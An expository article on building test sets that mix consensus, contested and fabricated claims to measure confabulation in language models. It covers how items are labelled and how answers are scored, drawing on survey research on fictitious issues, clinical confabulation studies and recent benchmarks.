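# Test sets that separate consensus, contested and fabricated claims to measure confabulation in language models

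## What a three-tier test measures and why one tier is not enough

A three-tier test set is a list of short claims that researchers put to a language model. Experts overwhelmingly accept the claims in the first tier and disagree about those in the second. The claims in the third tier sound plausible, but the test's makers invented them. Comparing the model's answers across tiers shows whether it goes along with invented claims, whether it doubts settled ones, and whether its confidence matches the level of expert agreement. No standard benchmark appears to combine all three tiers in exactly this form, but the design draws on existing methods. Psychologists and survey researchers have mixed invented items into questionnaires for decades, and computer scientists have built tests that each cover some of what the three tiers cover together.

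### What counts as confabulation

A three-tier test mainly measures confabulation, which is fluent, specific content that a model presents as fact although nothing supports it. For example, a model confabulates when a user asks about a treaty that never existed and it supplies the signatories and the year.

Confabulation is a clinical term. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a review of research on false memories, traces it to Korsakoff's descriptions of patients with amnesia. *Stranger than Fiction*, a paper on confabulation in everyday life, describes Henry, a man with frontal brain damage. Henry correctly reports that he is married with four children, but he fills a gap in his memory by saying he has been married for 4 months, when it has been 30 years. When someone asks how he can have four children after 4 months, he explains the inconsistency with a second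 false answer, that they are adopted.

Henry believes what he says, so he is not lying. A language model's answers alone cannot show whether it has anything like sincerity, so the working definition leaves out intention and depends only on whether the content has support.

Ordinary error is harder to separate from confabulation. A reader can check that a model gave the wrong year for a real battle, but the wrong answer alone does not show whether the model learned the mistake from its training text or made the year up. An invented battle removes most of this ambiguity, because it has no correct year and the model could not have learned a wrong one from its training text. Clinicians face a similar difficulty. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist while waiting for a scan that he had come to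 the hospital that day with a friend who needed admission. The friend did not exist, and the radiologist suspected nothing. Most confabulations are plausible like this one, and spotting them requires already knowing the facts, as testers do when they have invented the item themselves.

"Hallucination" is a more common and broader term than "confabulation". *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of scientific answers, notes that researchers use the vocabulary inconsistently. It uses "hallucination" for output that brings in information not grounded in reality, "factuality" for agreement with facts about the world, and "faithfulness" for agreement with a source the model has been given. A summary can therefore be faithful to a document and still wrong. *ReFACT* defines confabulation as fluent, plausible scientific text that is factually incorrect. Wang and colleagues made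 the test items by corrupting true answers, for instance by changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". A model that overlooks such a change has failed to detect someone else's error, which is different from making something up. The definition used here depends on whether a claim is supported rather than whether it is true, so a model that invents a detail has confabulated even if the detail happens to be right.

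### The three tiers and the right response to each

| Tier | Example claim | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The Earth's outer shell consists of plates that move. | Affirm it |
| Contested | People who give an opinion on a non-existent law have usually worked out a meaning from its name. | Report that researchers disagree |
| Fabricated | Cholarine is a compound that cities use to purify drinking water. | Say that it is false, or that it cannot be verified |

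The contested example comes from an ongoing dispute in survey research over how people answer questions about unfamiliar names. *Pseudo-Opinions in Online Surveys* (Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues, 2023) describes the two sides. One holds that people make an educated guess at the name's meaning and answer accordingly. The other holds that they take the path of least effort, in the extreme case by a "mental coin-flip". Most of the recent literature favours the educated guess, but Andersen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in an online survey of adults in Germany, where quicker, more automatic answers went with more opinions on organisations that did not exist. A model that flatly affirms or denies the claim in the table treats an open question as settled. It may say which view most specialists favour, provided it also reports the disagreement.

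Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) invented the term "cholarine" for *The Over-Claiming Technique* and listed it among real scientific terms in a questionnaire. A working test would need a word that had never appeared in print. Two responses count as right in the fabricated tier because a model has no sure way of telling an invented thing from an obscure one. People have the same trouble. In 1980 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans about two pieces of legislation that Smith (1981) calls extremely obscure in *Nonattitudes*, a review of the early literature. Four decades later, Andersen and colleagues describe one of them, the Agricultural Trade Act, as fictitious. An answer such as "I have no record of this" is correct whether or not the model could have established that the thing does not exist.

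An abstention is an answer in which a model says that it does not know or cannot verify the claim. Whether it is a good answer depends on the claim's tier. "I cannot verify that" is a good reply to a fabricated claim about cholarine, but a bad reply to the consensus claim that tectonic plates move.

### How a single tier misleads

Suppose a test has 100 claims in each tier, and consider some models whose answers depend only partly, or not at all, on the content of the claims.

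| Answering policy | Consensus | Contested | Fabricated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every claim | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Report a dispute every time | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Reject every claim | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Pick one of the three responses at random | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% | about 33% |
| Tell real from invented, but affirm everything real | 100% | 0% | 100% | 67% |

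A model that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test made only of invented claims, even though it would also deny that the Earth's plates move. A developer who trained against such a test could raise the score simply by making the model deny more claims. Tests made only of accepted facts reward a model for accepting every claim. On a test made only of contested claims, the best performer might be a model that finds two sides to every question. On settled questions, that habit produces false balance, which means presenting the matter as if experts were divided on it.

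The average score also hides the problem. The three fixed policies and the random one all average 33%, though users would see a different fault in each. The four can be distinguished only by their separate scores on each tier. The average is even more misleading when the tiers are unequal in size. If four in five claims were real and settled and the fifth were invented, a model that accepted everything would score 80%.

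The last row of the table shows why two tiers are not enough either. The model in that row would get a perfect score on a test with only consensus and fabricated claims. It can tell real topics from fabricated ones, but it gives users no sign that some real questions remain open, and only a contested tier would reveal that failure.

### Confidence

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to each of fifty answers, about forty should be correct. Calibration differs from accuracy, since a model that is often wrong can be well calibrated if it is suitably unsure. It also differs from a general readiness to say yes. Paulhus and colleagues make the second distinction in people, describing overconfidence as the tendency to overestimate one's chance of having answered correctly, whereas a yes-leaning respondent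 needs little prompting to claim that something is familiar.

Overall calibration can also mislead. If the model that accepts all 300 claims gives each answer 33% confidence, its calibration across the whole test is perfect, because a third of its answers are right. But it is 67 points underconfident on the consensus claims, where it is always right, and 33 points overconfident on the contested and fabricated claims, where it is always wrong. Its confidence is the same for plate movement as for cholarine, so it doesn't help a user tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

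A test that records a single confidence percentage without saying what it refers to will mix confidence that the claim is true with confidence that the model's response is right. Confidence in the claim ought to be high for consensus claims, intermediate for most contested ones, and low for fabricated ones. Confidence in the response need not follow that pattern. For example, a model might be unsure whether survey respondents guess at meanings but very sure that researchers disagree about it.

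### Human precedents

The best-known fabricated item in survey research is the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that never existed. *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item, describes how the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether the act should be repealed. Smith reports that 33% of a Cincinnati-area sample gave an opinion in the 1980 study by Bishop and colleagues. Researchers call such answers pseudo-opinions.

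Smith gives three common reasons why people answer questions about invented things. Some confuse the invented thing with a real one, and others have no idea what the question means but pick an answer to hide this. Many read a meaning into the name. Respondents who had never heard of the Monetary Control Act, one of Schuman and Presser's obscure bills, seem to have assumed from its name that it would curb inflation, and favoured it for that reason. The act actually dealt with bank regulation. A well-made invented term gives a language model the same kind of cue, though this does not show that the model produces its answer in the same way.

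How often people fall for invented items depends heavily on the set-up. Andersen and colleagues list earlier studies with rates from 10–15% up to about 70%. The rate can also be higher among more engaged people. In *Fictitious issues revisited*, Sturgis and Smith (2010) found that Britons who reported more interest in politics were more likely to evaluate policy issues that did not exist.

The form of the question also matters. In one of Bishop's experiments, as HuffPost reports, an explicit option to say "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share with an opinion on the fictitious act from 24% to 4%. But Smith reports that explicitly offering "don't know" on survey questions in general typically raises the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. When Americans placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative in 1978, "don't know" went from 4.7% to 22.4% once interviewers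 offered it. The comparison between these studies is rough, but opinions on the fictitious act fell about as much as opinions on real matters. Results for the fictitious act alone therefore can't show whether the extra option made people more discerning or only more reluctant to give an opinion.

Neuropsychologists include questions that call for "I don't know" in their tests of confabulation. *The confabulation battery* (Dalla Barba, 2018) presents a set of questions for measuring how much, and in which areas of memory, a patient confabulates, with results from healthy French and Italian participants for comparison. Its "Don't Know" items are, as the name implies, questions to which a healthy person would be expected to admit ignorance; a natural example would be what they did on an ordinary day decades ago. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* reports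 the scores of one patient, C, who confabulated most about episodes in his own life. His score was raised on "Don't Know" questions of that type, but he showed no such rise on general knowledge. A single total score would have obscured this difference between types of question.

The closest equivalent of a tiered test for people is the questionnaire that "cholarine" comes from. It has 150 items in ten subject areas, from fine arts to consumer products, and respondents rate their familiarity with each from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6. Three items in every group of fifteen are invented, 30 in all. In 1972 Phillips and Clancy had used a simpler test, which listed only non-existent consumer items and added up the familiarity that people claimed. Paulhus and colleagues object that scoring only invented items discards information, since people who exaggerate will also do so about real things.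 Someone who answered 0 to every item would claim no familiarity with the invented ones, but would also show no knowledge of the real ones.

They therefore give each person one score for how well they tell real items from invented ones and another for how readily they claim familiarity at all. The formulas come from signal detection theory, which separates accuracy from a tendency to say "yes". The person who recognises the most real items is not necessarily the most accurate. In a preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with scores on an IQ test, and readiness to claim familiarity correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. The sample is small, but the two scores do seem to measure different things.

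Ann Speed of Sandia National Laboratories included the questionnaire in a battery of psychological tests for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, hoping that it would expose the model's tendency to supply false information (*Assessing the nature of large language models*, 2023). GPT-3.5 scored perfectly on two occasions, a day apart, and she dropped the measure as unable to detect hallucination. This is weak evidence, because it comes from two sittings with one model, now long superseded. The questionnaire was also old and public, so the model may have been trained on it. Speed doubted that earlier exposure to her tests was a major problem, because many of them are hard to find, but the 2003 paper prints a sample page and identifies "cholarine" as an invention. Even without such exposure, a perfect score wouldn't show that a model doesn't confabulate. The questionnaire collects only familiarity ratings, and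 a model that rates an unknown word at 0 may still produce a confident paragraph about it when a user asks what the word means.

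## How claims are chosen and assigned to tiers

A tier label is itself a factual claim. Labeling a statement "consensus" means claiming that specialists agree on it, and labeling it "fabricated" means claiming that nobody had made it before the test was written. Either label can be wrong, and a wrong label can cause a good answer to be scored as an error. Much of the work of building a tiered test is therefore finding evidence for the labels, and most of the rest is making sure that a model cannot guess the tier from how a claim looks.

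### Consensus claims

The most direct evidence for a consensus label is a survey of specialists that measures the expert share, the proportion who accept the claim. Few claims have such a survey, so builders often have to rely on documents in which specialists have already weighed the literature. These include official assessments, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and systematic reviews, which use a stated search method to gather all the studies on a question and judge them together. A systematic review is better evidence of what the research shows than of what specialists believe, because it doesn't count how many of them reject its conclusion.

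No natural cut-off separates consensus from dispute, and small surveys make it hard to tell which side of any cut-off a claim falls on. If 45 of 50 randomly chosen experts accept a claim, the 95% confidence interval for acceptance across the field is about 79% to 96%, so as many as one expert in five might not accept it. With 450 out of 500, the interval narrows to roughly 87–92%. A test builder might require the lower end of the interval to exceed 85% for the consensus tier, reserve the contested tier for claims accepted by 30% to 70% of experts, and drop everything in between. These thresholds are conventions, but the gap is worth the lost items because a claim near a single dividing line could fall on either side by chance. Experts without an opinion need to be counted separately, since they can make a claim look contested when few experts reject it. If 70% accept a claim, 2% reject it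 and 28% have no view, about 97% of those with a view accept it.

Curated scientific databases can supply labels for hundreds of narrow claims that no survey will cover. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 718 one-sentence claims from five specialist-curated databases covering molecular biology, planets around other stars and atomic nuclei. The databases don't label claims as supported or refuted, so the team inferred labels from the curators' decisions. In one cell-signalling database, they counted an interaction between two molecules as supported if the curators added it in 2025 with at least two publications behind it, and as refuted if it appeared in the 2020 release and the curators later rejected it. For claims that one protein switches a particular gene on or off, at least five papers had to agree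 on the direction.

Such rules are easy to apply consistently, but counting papers doesn't measure what share of experts accept a claim. Two papers may come from the same laboratory, and a handful of curators may not represent their field. The labels are most convincing for technical details that few people outside the curators' specialty have a view on.

A single paper is a much weaker basis for labeling a claim. For 406 of the biology claims, Ai and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 one reference abstract chosen by experts and asked for a verdict. The model's verdict matched the label 60.3% of the time, and 52.2% of the time with five abstracts from an automatic search. The model may have misread some abstracts, but an abstract also usually reports one experiment under particular conditions and can't show whether later work confirmed the result.

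### Contested claims

For the contested tier, builders need to show that people qualified in the field disagree about the claim as worded. They can cite a survey with a split result, or recent publications in which specialists take opposite sides on the same question, particularly if a review of the field also describes it as open. A single dissenting paper is not enough, because almost any settled claim has one.

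Asking two experts whether a claim is contested is much less reliable than surveying the field. If a field splits evenly on a claim, two specialists picked at random will agree half the time, so a two-person check will miss half of such disputes. If 80% of the field accepts a claim, there is a 64% chance that both specialists will accept it and the claim will be classed as consensus.

Experts may also disagree only because the wording is vague. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decide less, communicate more*, asked five clinical experts to judge health claims from Reddit posts, such as that pineapple juice helps with sinus problems. For each claim, the experts read ten abstracts of randomised trials that a search system had retrieved. They gave one verdict on what the abstracts showed and could add another based on their own clinical expertise. The second verdict was mainly for claims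 that trials are unlikely to cover. For example, doctors do not doubt that smoking is harmful, but no ethical trial could assign people to smoke. A test set needs to keep the two kinds of verdict separate, because the supplied evidence can fail to settle a claim on which experts agree, and a claim is contested only if experts are divided.

Joseph and colleagues measured the experts' agreement on both verdicts in a final round of five claims and found it very low. They used kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.124 for the verdict on the evidence and −0.184 for the experts' own views. The 0.124 understates how much the experts agreed. In 20 of the 25 judgements they said that none of the abstracts was relevant, and on three of the five claims they said so unanimously. When most answers fall into one category,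 raters would often agree by chance, so kappa can be low even when they mostly agree. Five claims are also too few for a stable estimate.

The reasons for the disagreements are more informative than the kappas. One poster wrote that herbs help with "regulating the cycle", which could mean easing menstrual symptoms or skipping periods altogether. The pineapple juice claim left it unclear whether the poster expected relief within days or gradually. Even if the poster had meant days, one expert might call the claim a minor inaccuracy and another a serious falsehood. In discussion, the experts often accepted each other's explanations but still preferred different labels. A builder who treated every such disagreement as a sign of a contested claim would fill the contested tier with vague sentences. A model would then lose marks for a sensible reply, such as a request to clarify "regulating".

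When specialists disagree about a claim, the remedy is to tighten the wording and have it rated again. Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *SFBench* with 197 claims about materials science. Ten specialists wrote claims in four fields, including lithium-ion batteries and thin-film semiconductors, and scored each one on five levels, from −2 (95% confident that current science and technology could not achieve it) to +2 (95% confident that they could). If a claim involved a low temperature or a high pressure, the writer had to give the value. A second specialist then scored the claim independently. If one thought it feasible and the other infeasible, the writer revised the text, changed the score if the reviewer's comments warranted it, and sent the claim back for a new rating. Agreement rose from 0.56 to 0.74 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.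 Some of that rise may come from writers deferring to their reviewers rather than from clearer wording.

A score of 0 on the five-level scale means that there is no strong argument for or against the claim. Two specialists who both give 0 agree that the matter is uncertain, so the right answer is that nobody knows yet. On a contested claim, each specialist may be quite sure and still contradict the other. The five levels therefore don't run from fabricated through contested to consensus. Costello and colleagues wanted claims on which experts agree, but someone building a set of contested items would be more interested in the claims that still divided the specialists after the author had made the wording precise.

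The reviewers also have to know the subject. Costello and colleagues point out that a specialist in superconductors is unlikely to judge claims about alloys reliably. Even within each of the four fields, writers drifted towards claims so close to their own research that a colleague could not assess them with confidence, so the team had to ask for claims that another expert in the field could reasonably judge. When one of two reviewers is working outside their specialty, a split verdict may show only that that reviewer doesn't know the literature.

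Disputes over values need a different filter. People disagree about "Governments should tax sugary drinks" partly because they weigh health against freedom of choice differently, and no experiment would settle that. A practical check is to ask each side what evidence would change its mind. If the two sides already accept the same facts, the claim doesn't belong in the test. "Taxes on sugary drinks reduce obesity" is a candidate, because evidence bears on it directly.

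Public controversy alone does not place a claim in the contested tier. Many people reject human evolution, but biologists overwhelmingly accept it, so the claim belongs in the consensus tier. A model creates false balance if it describes a scientific debate over whether humans evolved.

### When experts join the work

Builders often write the items themselves and bring in experts only to supply or check the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) report problems with this approach in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*. They assembled 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political practitioner helped write the political questions and their answers. The research team wrote the medical questions from public material, and a physician only answered them. The team then scored the experts' answers and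 those from OpenAI's long-superseded GPT-3.5 Turbo with twelve automatic measures related to hallucination.

The political expert's answers scored better than the model's, but the physician's answers, which were meant to be the standard of truth, scored considerably worse. They had a much higher density of factual claims (14.93 against 4.97) and no references to supporting evidence, while the model's answers averaged 1.78 references. The physician explained that doctors do not cite sources when they talk to patients, and when pressed for one he said "med school". The measures had therefore counted an ordinary professional habit as a sign of fabrication.

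Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must take part from the beginning. Their comparison only weakly supports this, since it involves one expert per subject and the subjects differ in other ways. For example, the law determines who may vote in Arizona, but a few symptoms are seldom enough for a diagnosis. The automatic measures were also at least as much at fault as the questions. Still, a physician who had helped plan the test could have warned the team how doctors answer patients. Builders of a tiered test can get the same benefit by asking specialists to describe a good answer to each item before anyone settles its label or writes the scoring rules.

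### Fabricated claims

The fabricated tier can hold two types of item, which call for different answers. The first treats an invented person, term, place, study or effect as real, as in "Cholarine purifies drinking water". The second is a false claim about a real thing, such as "Chlorine makes drinking water radioactive". Abstaining is acceptable for the cholarine claim, but a model should reject the chlorine claim as false, because facts about chlorine are available to it. Some items combine the two types, for instance by attributing a finding about a real drug to a trial that never took place. The builder then has to note which part is invented, because a good answer will challenge that part.

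Claims about real things that are written to be false can turn out to be true. Reversing an established claim is safer than making up a new detail, provided that someone has checked the original. Ai and colleagues produced 36 extra claims by swapping "activates" and "inhibits" in statements about pairs of proteins. For 33 of them, experts had confirmed the original, so the reversed version was false. The other three came from entries that the database's curators had removed. Experts found that these entries had the direction wrong, so reversing them produced true claims.

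Claims that scientists have withdrawn are a poor source of fabricated items. The same collection includes planets that astronomers announced and later found not to exist. A model that affirms one may be repeating a published paper rather than inventing anything, so such claims fit better in a separate group for measuring outdated knowledge.

Specialists can write false claims that are hard to spot. One claim in *SFBench* describes superconductivity at up to 5.18 K in an alloy of vanadium, iron, cobalt, nickel and platinum. It scores −2 because up to 80% of the alloy consists of magnetic elements, which tend to destroy superconductivity. Costello and colleagues' experts found claims like this much easier to write than feasible ones. For instance, they could raise the proportion of an element until a metal turned brittle, then describe a use that required it to bend. New feasible claims tended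 either to be obviously feasible or to need an experiment before experts would agree. A tiered test written this way could end up with false claims that are harder to judge than its true ones, which would distort any comparison between tiers.

### Invented names and their twins

An invented name has to look like a real one without being one. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) developed a detailed procedure for this, giving each obscure real term a "fabricated twin", an invented term with a similar form and apparent category. The twin of psyllium husk, a fibre supplement, is "Psyllyer humb". They tested whether a model told to play a survey respondent who has never heard of a product can rate it as if it knew nothing about it. Models still rated real terms with a good record 0.32 points higher than their twins on a seven-point scale. The same pairing suits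 a tiered test, because features that a real term shares with its twin cannot explain why a model treats the two differently.

The procedure began with obscure but verifiable terms from six areas, including skincare, food additives and brands. A language model from outside the families under study and a program that generates nonsense words produced 1,158 candidate twins. Lee and colleagues compared the candidates with real terms on letter patterns, predictability and length in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. They also tested how real the candidates seemed, and searched Wikipedia, its companion database Wikidata and the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex for the exact phrases. Finally, they asked the models under study whether they recognised each string, and discarded any candidate for which at least one model answered yes. This removed 697 candidates, about 60%. The experiment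 used 178 of the remaining 461.

As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, searches like these cannot prove that a name has never existed. An exact-phrase search misses variant spellings, other languages and unindexed pages. For technical terms, a builder can also ask specialists whether they have seen the term or know something similar under another name.

A fabricated name can also be too close to a real one. Someone who types "Psyllyer humb" may well have misspelled "psyllium husk", and a model that replies about the fibre may be correcting the error rather than confabulating. The twins carried traces of their originals. When the models were given no role, they rated the twins of well-regarded terms about 0.8 points higher than the twins of terms with a bad record. Test builders can reduce this problem by requiring a minimum difference in spelling and discarding names that readers take for misprints.

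Invented terms should be rated for plausibility on a scale rather than simply passed or failed. A test builder can give specialists a shuffled list of obscure real terms and invented ones, and ask how likely each is to be real. Invented terms that score within the range of the real ones are good candidates for the fabricated tier. Keeping the individual ratings lets the builder check later whether models accept the more plausible inventions more often.

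### Items written by language models

Language models can generate thousands of invented items, but their inventions tend to match what other models expect. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Meta write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in 17 academic subjects. The writing model marked one of the four answers as correct, although no fact made it correct. On average, the models chose the marked answer on 54% of the questions they answered, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. When the writing model first wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept and based the question on it, the rate rose to 86%, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph.

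Zhou and colleagues could explain only part of this. When a question was based on a paragraph, the marked answer was the longest of the four more than half the time for most of the models that wrote questions. But always choosing the longest answer would not produce a rate of 86%. Three AI researchers who tried 340 of the questions did much worse than the models. Most models from before ChatGPT did little better than chance, even one with 20 billion parameters, while small recent models succeeded even without instruction tuning. The team therefore suspects that the cause is in the pretraining data.

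An invention that seems natural to one model may therefore seem natural to another, which makes it a biased test item. The bias may also differ between companies, since models tended to do best on questions that their own family had written without a paragraph. Its direction is hard to predict, because shared expectations might lead a model to accept an item or help it recognise the style of an invention. The experiment doesn't settle this, because models had to choose one of four letters, and the main score measured whether they matched the marked answer, not whether they accepted the concept as real. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. Refusals are closer to what a tiered test measures, and they almost disappeared on the questions written from paragraphs. Claude 3 Opus, the only model that still refused noticeably often, answered 87% of those questions, compared with 44% of the questions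 written without a paragraph.

In one of the sample questions, Mistral Large was told to write about a completely made-up concept in chemistry but wrote about "quantum tunneling", which is a real phenomenon. Model-written items therefore need the same searches and expert checks as any others. Reporting results separately for items written by people, word-generating programs and models that aren't being tested would show whether the kind of author affects the results.

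### One topic in every tier

Test designers can draw a matched set of claims from the dispute over why people give opinions on fictitious laws. Each claim below completes the same sentence: "In opinion surveys, ___ raises the share of respondents who offer an opinion on a fictitious law."

| Tier | Words in the gap | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | the lack of a "don't know" option | Affirm it |
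| Contested | the lack of careful thought | Report that researchers disagree |
| Fabricated: false claim about a real thing | the presence of a "don't know" option | Say that it is false |
| Fabricated: invented referent | the presence of a Tavender probe | Say that there is no record of such a thing |

Bishop's experiment with the fictitious Public Affairs Act supports the consensus item. A builder would still want a recent methods review, or a poll of survey researchers, to show that the field accepts the claim. The false claim reverses the consensus item. The contested item gives Andersen and colleagues' side of the dispute. Before using it, a builder should ask researchers on both sides whether "careful thought" states their disagreement fairly. Otherwise, the item could end up like the claim about pineapple juice.

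The name "Tavender probe" would need a search before use to check that it isn't real, and printing it here has already made it unsuitable for a real test. All four claims are flat assertions of similar length. The contested one has no phrase like "some researchers believe" to mark it as contested, and the word "fictitious" appears in every tier. Each claim should go to the model in a separate conversation, because a model that saw the first and third together could infer that at least one was false.

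### Differences that give the tier away

Thousands of items are too many to match by eye, but a simple program can check whether surface features reveal an item's tier. Lee and colleagues report such checks as an AUROC, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen item of one type above one of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. They aimed to stay below 0.60 on length in tokens, but got 0.602 with a stand-in for OpenAI's tokenizer and 0.646 with Google's. These are modest failures, but length alone gave some information about which terms were real. The figures describe the whole collection of terms, not the 178 pairs used in the experiment.

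Differences in familiarity between tiers can distort results more than differences in length. If every consensus item is a textbook fact and every fabricated item is an unknown name, a model can get full marks on both tiers by affirming familiar claims and rejecting the rest. It would then deny real but obscure things when users asked about them. The consensus tier therefore needs obscure items too. Curated databases are a useful source because they hold many settled claims that few people have read about. Expert surveys are little help because they tend to cover well-known questions.

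### Screening with the models under test

Lee and colleagues' last screening step would undermine a confabulation test. They needed twins that the models knew nothing about, so they dropped any that a model claimed to recognise. After that step, models playing uninformed respondents claimed to recognise 0.0% of the twins. In a confabulation test, the same filter would remove the items that models fall for, so the measured rate of confabulation would be close to zero. However, the 697 discarded strings can't just be put back, because it is unclear whether the models' claims of recognition were false or the strings exist somewhere that the search did not reach.

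Lee and colleagues propose screening with models that take no part in the test, or dividing the models into groups so that each group screens items only for the others. This removes the direct circularity, although *Shared Imagination* suggests that models from different companies may share some blind spots. It is safer to decide by search and expert review, and to treat a model's claim to recognize an item only as a reason to search harder. Builders should also report how many items they discarded and why.

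The opposite filter distorts the consensus tier. In three of their five databases, Ai and colleagues removed the claims that a model could answer correctly without searching, which suited their purpose of comparing systems that search the literature. On the nuclear physics claims that remained, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working from memory matched the label 5% of the time and abstained on 95%. Those figures would be far too pessimistic as a measure of whether models doubt settled science, because the filter had already removed the claims that a model knew.

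### Items that age or leak

Labels go out of date. A new study may resolve a contested question or cast doubt on an accepted claim, and a company may give a real product a name that was invented for the test. Costello and colleagues argue that every feasibility benchmark should state when its experts made their assessments, and that systems should use only information available by then. For a tiered test, recording the evidence behind each label also helps, because someone can then repeat the search before the next use and retire items that have changed. If a model finished training before a claim's status changed and its answer matches the older label, the error reflects outdated knowledge rather than confabulation.

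Specialists wrote new claims for *SFBench* instead of extracting them from papers, which made it unlikely that models had already trained on the claims. But the claims and their explanations are now online, so this protection will weaken as developers train new models on more recent text. Consensus items lose little from publication, because models are expected to have learned them anyway. Items with invented names lose more, because a model that has trained on the test may identify a name as invented, and its score will then not measure how it handles unfamiliar names.

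Norman and colleagues want benchmark questions to be open, so that other researchers can repeat the tests and correct mistakes. Keeping the items secret helps keep them out of training data but makes bad labels harder to find. A workable compromise is to publish the method and a sample, let independent experts inspect the rest in confidence, and generate new invented names for each round of testing. If a model does much better on the published names than on new ones made by the same method, it has probably learned the published items.

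## How answers are scored in each tier

After the claims are labeled, a scorer turns the model's replies into numbers, and the scoring rules can change a result as much as the choice of model does. For example, a reply to "Cholarine purifies drinking water" may be one word or four paragraphs, and the scorer has to decide whether it treats cholarine as real.

### Response categories and the rates they give

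| Reply | Consensus claim | Contested claim | Fabricated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirms the claim | Right | Wrong: treats an open question as settled | Wrong: false acceptance |
| Reports that experts disagree | Wrong: false balance | Right | Wrong: false acceptance |
| Abstains | Wrong: false rejection | No credit, because the user doesn't learn of the dispute | Right for an invented name, incomplete for a false claim about a real thing |
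| Denies the claim | Wrong: false rejection | Wrong: treats an open question as settled | Right, unless the reply treats an invented name as real |
| Discusses the topic without a verdict | Record separately | Record separately | Record separately |

The false acceptance rate is the share of fabricated items that a model treats as real or true. A model that replies "No, cholarine is a bleaching agent" has denied the claim but accepted the invented compound as real, and has made up a use for it. A model that says chemists disagree about cholarine's safety has also accepted the compound as real. For items with an invented name, scorers should therefore record the model's verdict on the claim separately from whether it treated the name as real.

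The false rejection rate is the share of consensus claims that a model denies or declines to affirm. The total should be accompanied by a breakdown because some of these faults are worse than others. Denying that the Earth's plates move, for example, is worse than declining to say whether they do. One component of the rate, the share of consensus claims that the model reports as disputed, measures false balance. The corresponding figure for the contested tier is the share of claims that the model correctly reports as disputed.

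### Separating discrimination from caution

Signal detection theory needs a hit rate, which here is the share of consensus items the model accepts, and a false-alarm rate, which is the share of fabricated items it accepts. The theory assumes that each claim has some level of apparent truth for the model, and that the model accepts the claim when this level passes a cut-off. In the simplest version, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) sets out for human memory tests, the levels for the two kinds of item follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two centres.

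*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, gives the standard formulas. H is the hit rate, F is the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

A d′ of 0 means the model accepts invented claims as often as real ones. A negative c means it tends to accept claims, and a positive c means it tends to reject them. Three hypothetical models illustrate both measures.

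| Model | Consensus items accepted | Fabricated items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.90 | −0.70 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 2.49 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1.90 | 0.70 |

For model A, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.40) is −0.253. Their difference is 1.90, and half their sum with the sign reversed is −0.70. Model B is more cautious than A and affirms fewer real claims, but it discriminates better. If its developers made it less cautious, so that its hit rate matched A's 0.95, the theory predicts that it would accept about 20% of the fabricated claims, half of A's rate. Model C discriminates exactly as well as A but is more cautious, so someone who looked only at the fabricated tier would wrongly think C far better.

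These predictions depend on the bell-curve assumption, which a test builder can check. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, changed the order of the answer options and told models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI. Such changes should change c but not d′. If d′ also changes, the two numbers do not cleanly separate discrimination from caution. For models that give a graded confidence, the study instead computes d′ as √2 × z(AUROC), which avoids choosing a cut-off.

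A model's d′ also varies with how convincing the inventions are. *GeoContext* (2026) tests whether models confirm false claims about where a photograph was taken, and calculates the false alarm rate separately for decoys at different distances from the true place. A tiered test could calculate a separate rate for each level of plausibility, using the ratings that specialists gave to the invented terms. This would show how implausible an invention has to be before a model reliably rejects it.

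Abstentions are harder to score. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people judged whether their teammates were human or AI, and the researchers reported "Not sure" answers without counting them as either judgement. Suppose model C affirms 60 of 100 consensus claims, denies 5 and abstains on 35, and accepts 5 of 100 fabricated claims, rejects 15 and abstains on 80. If an abstention counts as a failure to accept, d′ is 1.90 and c is 0.70, as in the table. Leaving abstentions out gives a hit rate of 60/65 and a false alarm rate of 5/20, so d′ rises to 2.10 and c falls to −0.38, which makes the model appear to accept claims too readily. The first method is better for a tiered test because it keeps correct abstentions on invented terms in the score. Reports should give the abstention rate in each tier alongside d′ and c.

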